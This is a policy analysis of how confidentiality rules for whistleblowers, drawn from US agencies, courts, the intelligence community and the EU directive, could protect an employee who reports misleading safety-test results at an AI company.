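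Intelligence employees have had a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* raises the question of what they can do if someone reveals their identity against their will, and reports that Congress has since taken steps to address the problem. But the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, as amended to December 2024, does not list revealing a name among the reprisals it prohibits. An employee could try to argue that exposure was a "significant change" in her working conditions, which is on the list.

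The table compares the six rules. "None" means that the rule itself contains no such requirement.

| Rule | Who decides, and on what test | Who may receive the name | Warning to the reporter | Recipient's duty of secrecy | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General Act | The inspector general, if "unavoidable" in the investigation | No limit | None | None | None |
| Intelligence inspector general | The same test, but no test for giving it to prosecutors | No limit if unavoidable; otherwise Justice Department officials deciding on prosecution | None specific to names; three-day notice of official steps on urgent concerns | None | None |
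| Office of Special Counsel | The Special Counsel, if necessary because of imminent danger or crime | No limit | None in the statute; the office would try to contact her | None | None |
| SEC | The law on public proceedings for defendants; the SEC's discretion for other authorities | Defendants and listed authorities; also grand juries and potential witnesses in criminal cases | None | Yes for American authorities; assurances from foreign ones | None against the SEC |
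| NRC policy | An office director or the investigators, on six grounds | Depends on the ground; may include the company, Congress and other agencies | In writing, possibly afterwards | Other agencies must protect the names of formal "confidential sources" | Internal review |
| EU directive, Article 16 | A law must require disclosure, and it must be necessary and proportionate | Depends on that law; may include the accused | Beforehand, with written reasons, unless this would jeopardise the case | Safeguards under EU and national law | Penalties set by each member state |

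### The evaluator under three rules

Suppose a legislature copied these rules into an AI law, and the evaluator gave her name to the office that applied them. The office asks the company about its biological tests, and her manager replies that the team had a good reason to discount some of the model's answers. The evaluator has a detailed objection, but she is the only person who has raised it, so an investigator who repeats it to her manager will reveal who she is.

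Under the Inspector General Act's wording, the investigator should first interview the other eleven people and examine the scoring himself. If that fails, the head of the office could decide that disclosure was unavoidable and give the employee's name to her manager the same afternoon, without warning her. Under the Office of Special Counsel's wording, the office could not reveal her name, because a disputed test score is neither an imminent danger nor an imminent crime. Under Article 16, the office could reveal her name only if another law required it to, and would normally have to send her its reasons first.

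If the company plans to release the model on Friday, the Special Counsel's exception might now apply, although officials could disagree about whether the danger is imminent. Somebody might misuse the model within days or never, but if the company lets people download it, the company may be unable to take it back. Disclosure would still have to be necessary, and the office could probably warn the company about the test results without revealing who supplied them. Under the Inspector General Act's wording, Friday's release would not by itself justify naming her, but it might make disclosure unavoidable if the investigator no longer had time to interview everyone else.

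Now suppose the release is cancelled, but prosecutors want to know whether the company's earlier statements defrauded investors. Under the Special Counsel's wording, the office could not give them her name without her consent, because the possible crime is in the past. An office with the intelligence inspector general's wording could give it to them immediately, without showing that they needed it.

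### The case for broad exceptions

Investigators have to test what a reporter tells them. An evaluator who reports a problem may have misunderstood the scoring, for example, and her manager may be able to show this only if he knows what she objected to. An accused person also has an interest in knowing whether the accuser has a grudge. Investigators cannot pursue some reports without revealing who made them. If the evaluator complained that her manager had punished her for raising the problem, an official could hardly ask him about it without mentioning her. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore tells people who make such complaints that it will reveal their identity to the employer.

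A list of narrow exceptions may also leave out something important. The NRC's 1985 policy had no exception for urgent safety problems until the commissioners approved one in 1995. An official who discovered such a gap during an emergency might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving people in danger.

The NRC's experience suggests that broad exceptions do not deter everyone. According to its directive, most people who contact the agency accept the standard promise and give details on that basis. But the agency's records would not include anyone who read the list of exceptions and decided not to contact it.

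### The case for narrow exceptions

A reporter may not believe a promise of confidentiality if the office can break it whenever an investigation becomes difficult. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the US Attorney General in 2020 that, in his organisation's experience, most employees are afraid to report unless they know their identity is safe. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, wrote to the NRC about an earlier version of the agency's policy and said that many of POGO's sources did not trust the agency to keep their names from the companies it regulates. These accounts show that the fear exists but not how common it is, because both groups work with whistleblowers and campaign for stronger protection, and people who trusted the NRC had less reason to contact POGO.

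An intake body can also often respond to urgent danger without revealing a name. Even Taylor, who supported an exception for urgent danger, expected that the NRC could usually give a company enough information to fix an immediate safety problem without naming the source. An official who wants to stop Friday's release has to tell the company what is wrong with the model, and the evaluator's name would add little to that explanation.

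The choice depends partly on how many reports a broad exception would discourage. Suppose 100 people would report under a narrow exception, and investigators could prove 40 of the reports. A broad exception raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, because investigators can reveal names when they need to. They would then need 80 reports to prove the same 40 cases:

0.40 / 0.50 = 80%

The broad exception is better on this measure only if fewer than 20 of the 100 people keep quiet because of it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI companies. In a team of twelve, the evaluator may be the only person willing to report, so if the exception deters them, the intake body could never learn of the problem.

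A reporter who distrusts the exceptions can sometimes withhold her name. The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and needs the person's identity only before it pays a reward. The Office of Special Counsel refers anonymous disclosures to the inspector general of the agency concerned rather than pursuing them itself. The NRC accepts anonymous calls, but its staff should record the caller's number if caller ID shows it, and tell the caller they have done so. The evaluator would therefore be wise not to call from her desk phone, since the number could identify her.

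### Writing a better exception

The NRC deals with the conflict by promising two levels of confidentiality. Everyone gets the standard protection, but someone who would otherwise refuse to talk may become a "confidential source" with a signed agreement. If an overriding safety issue arises and the source does not agree to give the company her name, the staff must take the question to the commissioners who run the agency. Another agency that wants the name must show that its legal duties require the information and promise the same secrecy. Staff may visit the source in a rental car so that nobody notices a government vehicle outside her house.

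This gives nervous reporters a stronger promise without slowing down every case, but it favours people who know how to ask for it. The evaluator might give her name under the standard promise and only afterwards learn about the stronger one. An AI law could avoid this problem by giving everyone the stronger promise, especially since an office dealing with only a few companies would probably receive far fewer reports than the NRC.

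Such a law could combine the best parts of the existing rules. It could allow disclosure only when it is "unavoidable", the standard in the Inspector General Act, and require the investigator to record in writing which other sources of evidence he had tried. An official outside the investigation would then decide whether to allow the disclosure. In the evaluator's case, that official might notice that nobody had asked the company for the raw scores, which could settle the dispute without involving her.

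If the official approved, the office could send the evaluator the reasons and wait a week before revealing her name. In that time, she might find a colleague willing to raise the same objection, or agree to a limited disclosure to the company's outside lawyers. The law could allow a shorter wait when people were in immediate danger, but require the office to first try a warning that didn't name her. The law should protect identifying details as well as the name, and apply however the report arrived, so that nobody loses protection by using the wrong form.

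Any authority that received the name could have the same duty of secrecy and need the same approval before passing it on, and officials who ignored these rules could face penalties. The rules would ensure that a referral could not easily be used to get around the original promise of secrecy, though they could not determine what a defendant is entitled to learn in court.

Prosecutors would probably object to the week's notice, because a nervous reporter might warn a colleague who was under investigation. The law could let them ask a judge to postpone the notice for, say, 90 days at a time. The evaluator might then learn late that prosecutors had her name, but they would have to justify each extension to the judge.

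## What happens to the reporter's identity in court?

Once the government takes the evaluator's company to court, a judge can overrule an intake body's promise to keep her name secret. Whether that happens depends mostly on how the government uses her report. Suppose she tells an official about the second test run, and he then obtains the raw scores, the drafts of the published summary and statements from some of her colleagues. The government can prove its case with this evidence, and the company can defend itself without knowing who made the report.

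But suppose she also met alone with the officer who approved the summary and warned him that it was misleading. If the government has to prove that he knew it was misleading, she may be its only witness, and he will want to challenge her account of the meeting.

### The informer's privilege

US courts let the government withhold the names of people who report violations of law to the officials who enforce it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roviaro v. United States* (1957). Albert Roviaro drove through Chicago with an informer, called John Doe in the court records, and picked up a package of heroin on the way. A policeman was listening from the trunk of the car. The trial judge let the government keep Doe's name secret and convicted Roviaro. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Doe had taken part in the transaction and was the only person other than Roviaro who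 could contradict the policeman's account of their conversation.

The justices left judges to decide case by case, weighing the public's interest in people giving information to the government against the defendant's right to prepare a defence. The judge considers the charge, the possible defences and how much the informer's testimony might matter. If the name is "relevant and helpful" to the defence, or essential to a fair decision, the government loses its privilege to withhold it. The government can still refuse to reveal the name, but the judge may then dismiss the case. Justice Clark, who dissented, wrote that the government dropped prosecutions every day for this reason.

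The privilege belongs to the government, so the evaluator cannot require an official to use it. It also ends once the people who would resent her report know who made it, for example if her company has already identified her from its access logs. The Supreme Court defined the privilege as covering reports of violations of law, so it may not cover a warning about a dangerous but lawful release.

Later courts have distinguished between informers who took part in a crime and those who only gave the police a lead. In *McLawhorn v. State of North Carolina* (Boreman, 1973), an informer had arranged a cocaine sale and handed over part of the money, so the federal appeals court held that the state had to name him. The court would ordinarily have let the state withhold the name of a "mere tipster".

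The evaluator does not clearly belong to either group. She took no part in any crime, but she saw the test results. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 63*, a guide to California criminal cases, warns that an eyewitness will usually count as a material witness, whose name the defence can obtain. Whether she is an eyewitness depends on the charge. If prosecutors accuse the company of publishing a fraudulent summary, a judge could reasonably treat her as a tipster, because she may not have seen anyone write or approve it. But her private meeting with the officer would make it much harder to treat her as one.

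A judge who is unsure can question the informer under oath without the defence present and seal the transcript. Boreman recommended this because a judge otherwise has to guess whether the informer knows anything useful to the defendant. In the evaluator's case, the judge would learn about the meeting before deciding whether to reveal her name to the company.

### What prosecutors must hand over

The Supreme Court held in Brady v. Maryland (1963) that prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence that could affect the verdict or the sentence. If the evaluator mentioned in her report that a colleague had a plausible reason to discount some of the model's answers, prosecutors would probably have to disclose that even if they never called her as a witness. They might be able to leave out her name, but the company could try to identify her by asking the colleague whom he had told about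 his reason.

Under Giglio v. United States (1972), prosecutors must also disclose evidence that makes a government witness less believable, such as a promise not to prosecute him. If the evaluator testified while hoping for a reward from the SEC, the defence would be entitled to know, because a jury might think the money gave her a reason to exaggerate.

A witness's earlier statements are also hard to keep from the defence. In Jencks v. United States (1957; text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court reversed a union president's conviction because his lawyers had not received two witnesses' earlier reports to the FBI. Congress then passed the Jencks Act. Under the Act, after a government witness testifies in a federal criminal trial, the defence can obtain her earlier statements on the same subject if the government holds them. These could include every message the evaluator sent through an official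 mailbox, so a careless remark about her manager might come up in cross-examination.

The Constitution also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Prosecutors therefore generally cannot read out what the evaluator told investigators instead of calling her to testify. They also can't use a false name to hide her identity from the defendant. The California Court of Appeal notes in *Department of Fair Employment and Housing v. Superior Court* (2022) that testimony from a witness whose identity the defendant does not know violates this right.

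### Civil enforcement

Most breaches of the AI laws would lead to a civil case, in which a state attorney general asks a court to fine the company. The government can protect the reporter's name more easily in a civil case, because the right of confrontation and the Brady and Jencks duties apply to criminal trials. But the company can still seek the name through discovery, the stage before trial when each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath.

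The Labor Department has used the informer's privilege to protect hundreds of employees in a single case. In *In re Perez* (Trott, 2014), the department had sued a Washington State agency for not paying social workers overtime, and 400 of the nearly 2,000 affected employees had given it statements. Of the 400, 150 agreed to be named. The department gave the agency the other 250 statements with names, office locations and unusual job titles removed. A federal appeals court let the 250 stay unnamed because the department would rely on the other 150 at trial and the agency already had its own employment records.

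If the agency knew nothing else, the probability that any one of the remaining 1,850 employees had given a statement was 250/1,850, or about 14%. But in the evaluator's case, only twelve people saw the results, so even if three of them agreed to testify, the company would have just nine others to consider.

If the evaluator is one of the three who testify, the company might still not know that she started the investigation. But her own statements would probably reveal it. In the Ninth Circuit case *In re Walsh* (2021), the Labor Department had agreed to give a plastering company the names and unredacted statements of the informers who would testify. Under a similar agreement, a statement from the evaluator dated weeks before anyone else's would show that she came forward first.

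The parties in that case disagreed about when the company should get the names. The department wanted to wait until 75 days before trial. The judge ordered it to hand them over earlier, so that the company could use them when asking him to decide the case without a trial. The Ninth Circuit let the order stand even though the case had no trial date. Since many civil cases settle, a reporter could lose her anonymity even if the case never goes to trial.

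Judges also differ on informers who will not testify. JD Supra describes a case in which a trial judge sided with employers who wanted these informers' statements, which might have contradicted those of the government's witnesses. These cases are all federal, but California's attorney general could sue in state court, where a judge would apply California's own version of the privilege. That version requires a similar weighing of interests.

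Government lawyers sometimes reveal a report by accident. According to Mondaq's *SEC Inadvertently Produces Whistleblower Complaint But Then Obtains Protective Relief*, SEC staff once gave the other side 11 privileged e-mails during discovery, one of which forwarded a whistleblower's complaint. The agency later obtained protection from the judge, but people who have already read a reporter's name will still know it.

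The evaluator has less protection if she talks to lawyers for private investors who are suing the company, because the government's privilege does not cover what she tells them. Troutman's *Securities Action Plaintiff Required to Identify Confidential Informants* describes a 2011 case against the ratings firm Arbitron in which a judge ordered investors to identify the 11 former employees they had cited as confidential informants. The investors' lawyers may have promised secrecy in good faith, but they had no privilege like the Labor Department's to support that promise.

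### Proving that the employer knew

Now suppose there is no government case, and the evaluator's manager moves her off biological testing two months after she reports. To win a retaliation claim, she usually has to show that he, or someone who influenced him, knew or suspected that she was the reporter. If the reporting channel kept her identity completely secret, she couldn't show this, but then the report probably wasn't why he moved her. Retaliation is difficult to prove if he guessed correctly that she was the reporter and told no one.

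The company's search for the reporter may be her best evidence. If the security team checked who had opened the results file and sent her manager what it found, her lawyer can ask for that message in discovery. Without such records, she would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as that her manager had praised her work a week before the report and that she was the only one of the twelve he moved. If she reported anonymously, she also has to prove that the report was hers. The access code for her mailbox would be good evidence if the office had kept the conversation.

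The next step, proving that the report influenced the decision, is easier under newer laws. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill, approves of its "contributing factor" test, which SB 53 also uses. The evaluator would have to show only that, more likely than not, her report played some part in the transfer, even if her manager had other reasons. SB 53 and the model law that Ganz and Koch recommend then require the company to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway. The test doesn't help her much, though, if she cannot show that anyone suspected her of reporting.

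California goes further for some claims, with a rebuttable presumption that an employer acted unlawfully if it punished an employee within 90 days of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule to the federal bill. In their draft wording, the 90 days start when the employee reports, which works badly for someone whose name stays secret. If the company took four months to identify the evaluator and dismissed her the next day, the presumption would have expired a month earlier. Lawmakers could fix this by starting the 90 days when the employer first suspects her, though she might then have to prove when that was.

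Ganz and Koch also recommend protecting people whom an employer perceives to be whistleblowers, even if they reported nothing. This matters a great deal in a small team, where a manager who relies on access logs may well punish the wrong person. That person might have no claim under a law that protects only people who actually reported. California's general whistleblower statute already covers employees whose employer believes they reported a violation to the government.

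Such a rule also helps the real reporter, because she can sue over what her manager believed without confirming that he was right. The company's lawyers could still ask her under oath whether she had contacted the authorities. The government can sometimes block such questions. In 2023 the Department of Labor joined a private lawsuit in New York after learning that employers planned to ask two former employees about their contacts with the department. Its lawyers attended the interviews and objected to questions that might have revealed informers. A state attorney general could try the same, but the evaluator might find it hard to win a case about her report while declining to say whether she made one.

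### Suing under another name

A lawsuit normally begins with a public document that names the person suing. Even if the evaluator's manager only suspected her before, he now has her own account of what she reported and when, and future employers can find it online. She could ask to sue as "Jane Doe". This would hide her name from the public, but it probably wouldn't hide it from the company, which needs to know who she is to defend its decision to move her.

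Federal courts on the West Coast follow *Does v. Advanced Textile Corp* (Pregerson, 2000), a case brought by 23 garment workers on Saipan, a Pacific island under US rule. The judge has to weigh how severe the threatened harm is, whether the fear is reasonable and how vulnerable the person is, against any unfairness to the other side and the public's interest in knowing the name. The court let the workers hide their names even from their employers in the early stages. Pregerson treated dismissal and blacklisting as ordinary retaliation, but considered the workers' situation extraordinary because losing their jobs could lead to deportation, and to debts for which they feared arrest in China.

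An evaluator on a work visa could make part of this argument because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, many AI employees may stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. A citizen with savings and good job prospects would have a weaker case. But some judges allow anonymity more readily. In *Felix v. Symantec Corp* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let two whistleblowers from a technology company appear in public filings as "FE1" and "FE2", since future employers in a close-knit industry might refuse to hire them. The whistleblowers were witnesses rather than parties, the defendants probably knew their names already, and the judge warned that he might reconsider if a pending settlement failed.

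California's state courts are stricter. In its 2022 decision involving a Cisco engineer who feared violence against his family in India, the California Court of Appeal held that a judge may allow a pseudonym only if an overriding interest can't be protected by less drastic means. Unless a statute allows it, the court said, this should happen "only in the rarest of circumstances." A Los Angeles judge still let a former city employee sue anonymously in August 2025, partly because of her career prospects, according to the Daily Journal's *Plaintiff pseudonym OK'd in Manhattan Beach discrimination suit* (2025).

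Three months later, the Court of Appeal ruled in a defamation case that a reasonable fear of an employer learning about private allegations was not enough to justify a pseudonym (Oncidi, *Roe v. Smith, 116 Cal. App. 5th 227 (2025)*, 2026). Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, expects people who sue their employers to face a steep burden if they want to use pseudonyms (*John Doe's Days May Be Numbered in California Lawsuits*, 2025). Despite the firm's clientele, its reading of the decision seems right. California statutes already let some plaintiffs use pseudonyms, such as people who sue over sexual images shared without their consent, and legislators could extend this protection to AI whistleblowers.

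California judges apply the same test before they seal part of a court file, which removes it from public view. The evaluator probably has a better chance of getting the biological test results sealed than of hiding her name, because publishing the results could endanger other people.

### What the intake officer can promise

The Labor Department told the social workers in Trott's case that it would keep their names confidential unless they agreed to release them or a court ordered it to. That is a good starting point for an AI office, though it leaves out several things the evaluator would want to know before giving her name. An honest intake officer could tell her that:

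- The office will not give the company her name unless she agrees, a court orders it or a clause in the office's own statute allows it. He should show her the clause, including any that lets the office share names with prosecutors.
- If the company asks a court for her name, the office intends to oppose the request, but the judge may overrule it.
- The company may work out who she is from the report or from its own records, whatever the office does.
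- The office will try to prove the case without her. If she has to testify, the company will learn her name, possibly months before any trial.
- If the company retaliates and she sues, she will probably have to use her own name. The office will keep a dated record of her report that she can use as evidence.

He cannot promise that she will never have to testify, because a court can order her to. He also should not tell her that the ban on retaliation makes it unnecessary to keep her name secret, since she may be unable to prove that her manager suspected her of making the report.

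The officer could then go through her report with her and separate what other people or documents can confirm, such as the second run and the raw scores, from what only she knows, such as her meeting with the officer who approved the summary. She might start with the records that investigators should request and talk to a lawyer before describing the meeting. If she never describes it, she is more likely to remain a tipster, but the government may be unable to prove that the officer who approved the summary knew it was misleading.

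## What does the US intelligence community's system show?

The evaluator's test results could help someone make a biological weapon, so she can't safely publish them to prove that her company's summary is misleading. Employees of US intelligence agencies have long had a similar problem. When they suspect an agency of abusing its powers, their evidence is often in classified documents, and publishing those can be a crime and can endanger people. Congress therefore named a few officials and legislators who may receive this evidence, and set rules for reporting to them.

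LawAI describes the same tension at AI companies. A law that protected every disclosure about an advanced model would protect an employee who published details that criminals or foreign governments might use to reproduce the model's dangerous capabilities. It could also let a company obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone with access to them.

### The "urgent concern" process

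The U.S. Code sets out how an intelligence employee can take a serious problem to Congress:

1. The employee gives a written complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the official in charge of the intelligence agencies. Contractors' employees can do the same. Since December 2024 former employees can too, if the complaint concerns their time in the job.
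2. The inspector general decides whether the complaint is an "urgent concern". This means a serious abuse, violation of law or other flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting one. Disagreements about policy do not count.
3. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, starting when the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress.
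4. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
5. If it does not, the employee may go to the committees herself. She must first give the Director a statement of her complaint, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on contacting the committees securely.

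A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. But the Director has no deadline for giving the security instructions, and courts cannot review what the Director or the inspector general does in this process. The employee may tell a committee member right away that she has filed a complaint and when, but not what it contains.

The direct route may also leave an employee with a strong complaint fewer options than one with a weak complaint. Employees can use it only if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or fails to pass it on accurately. If the inspector general finds it credible and the Director then withholds it, the statute gives the employee no other way to deliver it.

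The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). It found that three were not urgent and that two came from ineligible people. Another person withdrew their complaint, and one complaint was still open. One of the ineligible people worked for a defence contractor that did not count as part of the intelligence community.

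The evaluator would be ineligible for the same reason. A colleague might qualify if their company had a contract with an intelligence agency, but only for a complaint about an intelligence activity, such as how the agency used the company's model.

The inspector general's hotline received 318 complaints of all kinds in the same period, and the office listed only 11 of them, about 3%, as anonymous. At corporate hotlines, more than half of reports are anonymous. The true share at the inspector general's hotline may be higher than 3%, because the office sorted complaints by the person's organisation and some people may have named their agency but not themselves. Intelligence employees may also trust the office more, or they may assume that access records would identify them anyway.

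### Protection from reprisals

The U.S. Code forbids officials from punishing or threatening anyone for complaining to the inspector general, unless the complainant knew the complaint was false or wilfully ignored whether it was true. Separate provisions cover personnel decisions, such as dismissal, and the revocation of security clearances. Clearances need their own rule because an employee who loses one usually can't do the job. An AI company could put the evaluator in a similar position by cutting off her access to unreleased models.

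Contractors are vulnerable to both the agency, which can withdraw their access, and their own employer, which can dismiss them. In one case, a contractor alleged that two officials had withdrawn the contractor's access and urged the contracting firm to end the contractor's work. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community closed the case without substantiating the allegation.

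An employee or contractor who alleges a reprisal must first use their own agency's complaint process. After that, they can ask the intelligence inspector general for an External Review Panel, which considers whether the agency made a clear error. The inspector general's office closed three requests in the six months to March 2026 and still had 28 under evaluation. At that rate, clearing them would take more than four years, though the office moved the programme to its legal staff in February to speed it up.

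The office also completed six reprisal investigations in that period and found partial support for the allegations in one. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023. In two, CIA employees said they had suffered reprisals partly for using the urgent-concern process. Most of the allegations may have been wrong, or reprisals may be hard to prove. The published summaries are too short to tell which.

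All of these reviewers belong to the executive branch. The inspector general works under the Director's general supervision. The Director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

Intelligence employees have a clearer rule on nondisclosure agreements than the evaluator does. Since December 2024, a person who follows the security procedures can give the inspector general classified information, including information they were not cleared to see, without breaching such an agreement. They must still store and handle the documents properly. The federal trade-secret immunity that the evaluator would rely on does not address breach of contract.

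### The 2019 complaint about President Trump

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about a telephone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The Department of Justice later acknowledged that the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had decided that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible. The acting Director's office asked the department for advice instead of forwarding the complaint within seven days.

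The Department of Justice's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the Director had no duty to send the complaint to Congress. The statute then covered only intelligence activities under the Director's authority, and the department's lawyers did not think a president's call to a foreign leader was one. Congress received the complaint in late September, about three weeks after the seven-day deadline, when the dispute was already public. The House impeached Trump that December.

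The department's reading was defensible, since Congress had designed the process for intelligence activities and not for everything a president does. But it let lawyers who worked for the president's administration overrule the inspector general on a complaint about the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) describes how Congress addressed the question of who has final authority over what counts as urgent. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide, and extended the definition to any intelligence activity of the federal government that is a matter of national security. A similar call might still fall outside the definition, but the inspector general would decide.

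Some politicians and news outlets circulated the name of a suspected author, and in January 2020 the Chief Justice, who was presiding over the Senate trial, declined to read out a senator's question that contained a name. The inspector general's identity exception had little to do with these events, because the confidentiality clause restricts only the inspector general. It did not stop a senator, a journalist or the president from naming a suspected author.

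The attention has also lasted for years. In April 2026, ODNI's statement *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* criticised the complaint for relying on second-hand information and described its author as a self-declared Democrat. An investigator may reasonably want to know about possible bias, but publishing a reporter's politics gives people another clue to the reporter's identity.

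### The 2025 complaint about Director Gabbard

Another intelligence employee took a one-page complaint to the inspector general in April 2025 and completed it on May 21, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers. The complaint concerned Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard. It alleged that, for political purposes, somebody had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

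In early June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 6 the employee asked for the Director's instructions on contacting the intelligence committees. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the allegation about the intelligence report did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the one about the lawyers. The employee's lawyers say they did not learn of this finding until February 2026, although the statute requires notice of each official action within three days.

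*Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least once a month. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide according to CBS News, became inspector general in October and raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She gave final approval on January 30, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Lawmakers got access at the start of February, about 240 days after the employee had asked for instructions. Only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees) could read the complaint, and they had to hand it back.

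Gabbard denies hiding the complaint, saying she never possessed it and first saw it about two weeks before her statement (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*). The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that she knew of it in June, but she says she believed the investigation had ended. She says she acted immediately when the inspector general's office told her in December that the complaint had to go to Congress. Fox's account is partly consistent with hers, since he wrote that she told him in December she had been unaware of the issue.

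The Director's general counsel argues that the law sets no deadline for the security instructions, and that the complaint was so highly classified because the employee had put very sensitive intelligence on the intake form. Whistleblower Aid replies that the employee deliberately left such intelligence off the form, not knowing who would read it, and that investigators asked for the sensitive evidence later. The lawyers concede that the general counsel may be "technically correct" about the deadline, but argue that no reasonable person would think the Director could wait indefinitely.

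Senator Mark Warner and other Democrats say Gabbard had to deliver the complaint within 21 days, according to The Jerusalem Post. The inspector general's flow chart weakens this argument, because it shows only complaints that appear credible going to Congress by that route. The statute is less clear. It requires the inspector general to send the complaint to the Director "upon making such a determination", which could cover a finding that the complaint appears credible or a finding that it does not.

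The wait for instructions is harder to defend. Gabbard may not have known about the request, but her office did, because the inspector general's counsel had sent it to her acting general counsel on June 6. The employee's access to Congress therefore depended on a lawyer in Gabbard's office telling her about a complaint that concerned her.

The dispute continued after the complaint was delivered. Gabbard says she provided security guidance, apparently meaning that she told the inspector general how to show the complaint to lawmakers, but the employee's lawyers want instructions that would let their client speak to the committees. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) includes a February 24 letter in which Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote that the employee still had no such instructions. They added that the copy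 of the complaint they read was heavily redacted, and that Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege to withhold the underlying intelligence report.

Fox would not have called the complaint urgent himself but respected Johnson's decision, according to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*. This is a reasonable argument that the delay did less harm than Democrats suggest. It does not resolve the lawyers' objection, because the employee's right to contact the committees did not depend on Fox agreeing with Johnson.

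### Keeping a name and delivering a report

In 2025 the promise of confidentiality seems to have held. The letters from the employee's lawyers and from Warner and Himes do not name the employee, and the lawyers dealt with the Director's office on their client's behalf. A stricter identity exception would not have sped up the complaint's delivery. In 2019 the complaint reached Congress within weeks, and faster delivery would not have stopped people from trying to name its author.

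The 2025 employee may still be easy to trace. Fox called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent-concern complaint. The agency that produced it would normally describe such a report only orally, and only to the Gang of Eight. Few employees can have seen it, so the pool of people who could have filed the complaint may be even smaller than the evaluator's twelve.

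Whistleblower Aid also cites a Washington Post report that Gabbard placed her adviser Dennis Kirk in the inspector general's office on May 9, 2025, while the complaint was in progress. He reportedly continued to answer to her. Her office said he was part of the transition team and had found evidence of politicisation among the inspector general's staff. The letter does not show that he saw the complaint or learned who made it. But an employee who knew of the arrangement might well have doubted that the office could keep a whistleblower's name from Gabbard.

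The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would address the delay by letting an employee contact the committees without instructions if the Director provided none within seven days. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this as a duty on inspectors general to provide guidance in that time, but the bill's wording is better for employees because a Director could no longer block them by staying silent. The intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025, has no section on whistleblowers.

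Under that rule, the 2025 employee could have gone to the committees from mid-June. The employee would still have had to work out how to discuss top-secret intelligence safely, and could have lost their clearance or been prosecuted for a mistake. The bill also would not help an employee whose complaint the inspector general finds credible but the Director withholds from the committees, as in 2019.

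### Classified information and company secrets

Officials classify information because its release could damage national security, and people need a clearance to see it. A company chooses its own trade secrets, usually for commercial reasons. The two can overlap, but a trade secret might be very valuable without being dangerous, such as a cheaper way to train a model. The evaluator's results might be dangerous even if no competitor would have any use for them.

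Gabbard's office cited the complexity of the classification as one reason for the delay in 2025. If an AI reporting office had to give special handling to every document marked "trade secret," a company could slow down reports by marking everything. The office therefore could not rely on the company's labels to decide how carefully to handle a report. It might store weapon-making instructions on a computer with no internet connection, and treat most other company secrets like the confidential business records that regulators already hold.

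The evaluator has an important advantage over an intelligence employee because her employer does not control her route to the government. She can take her results to California's attorney general without first getting security instructions from her company. Lawmakers would remove this advantage if they required employees to ask the company how to transmit sensitive information, or to wait for it to finish an internal investigation. The government may have its own reasons to ignore a report, for instance if it depends on the company's models.

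An AI company employee who reports a safety concern also lacks an inspector general with a legal right to see the company's records. The intelligence community's inspector general has direct access by law to all relevant records, whatever their classification. But the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community says that it often has to obtain records through staff who are close to the people under investigation, or even work for them, and that this creates opportunities for obstruction. An office that investigates AI companies would probably have the same problem with logs and test results on the companies' computers.

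No committee of Congress has a similar statutory role in receiving secrets from AI employees. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, but the urgent-concern process authorizes them to receive complaints about intelligence activities, not about a private company's safety tests. For a federal reporting office, LawAI prefers an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Before SB 53 passed, it wrote that the natural choice was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, if the government kept its reporting requirements for AI developers. Such an agency would know how to protect the evaluator's results, but it would not have an inspector general's access to records or any special link to Congress.

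### Should there be only one protected channel?

LawAI suggests a formal government channel could partly address companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if it were the only route the law protected. Companies would know where their secrets were going, and the office could train its staff and build secure rooms. This is a strong argument for results like the evaluator's. If she could choose among five offices, all five would need to store information about biological weapons safely, and she might pick the least secure one.

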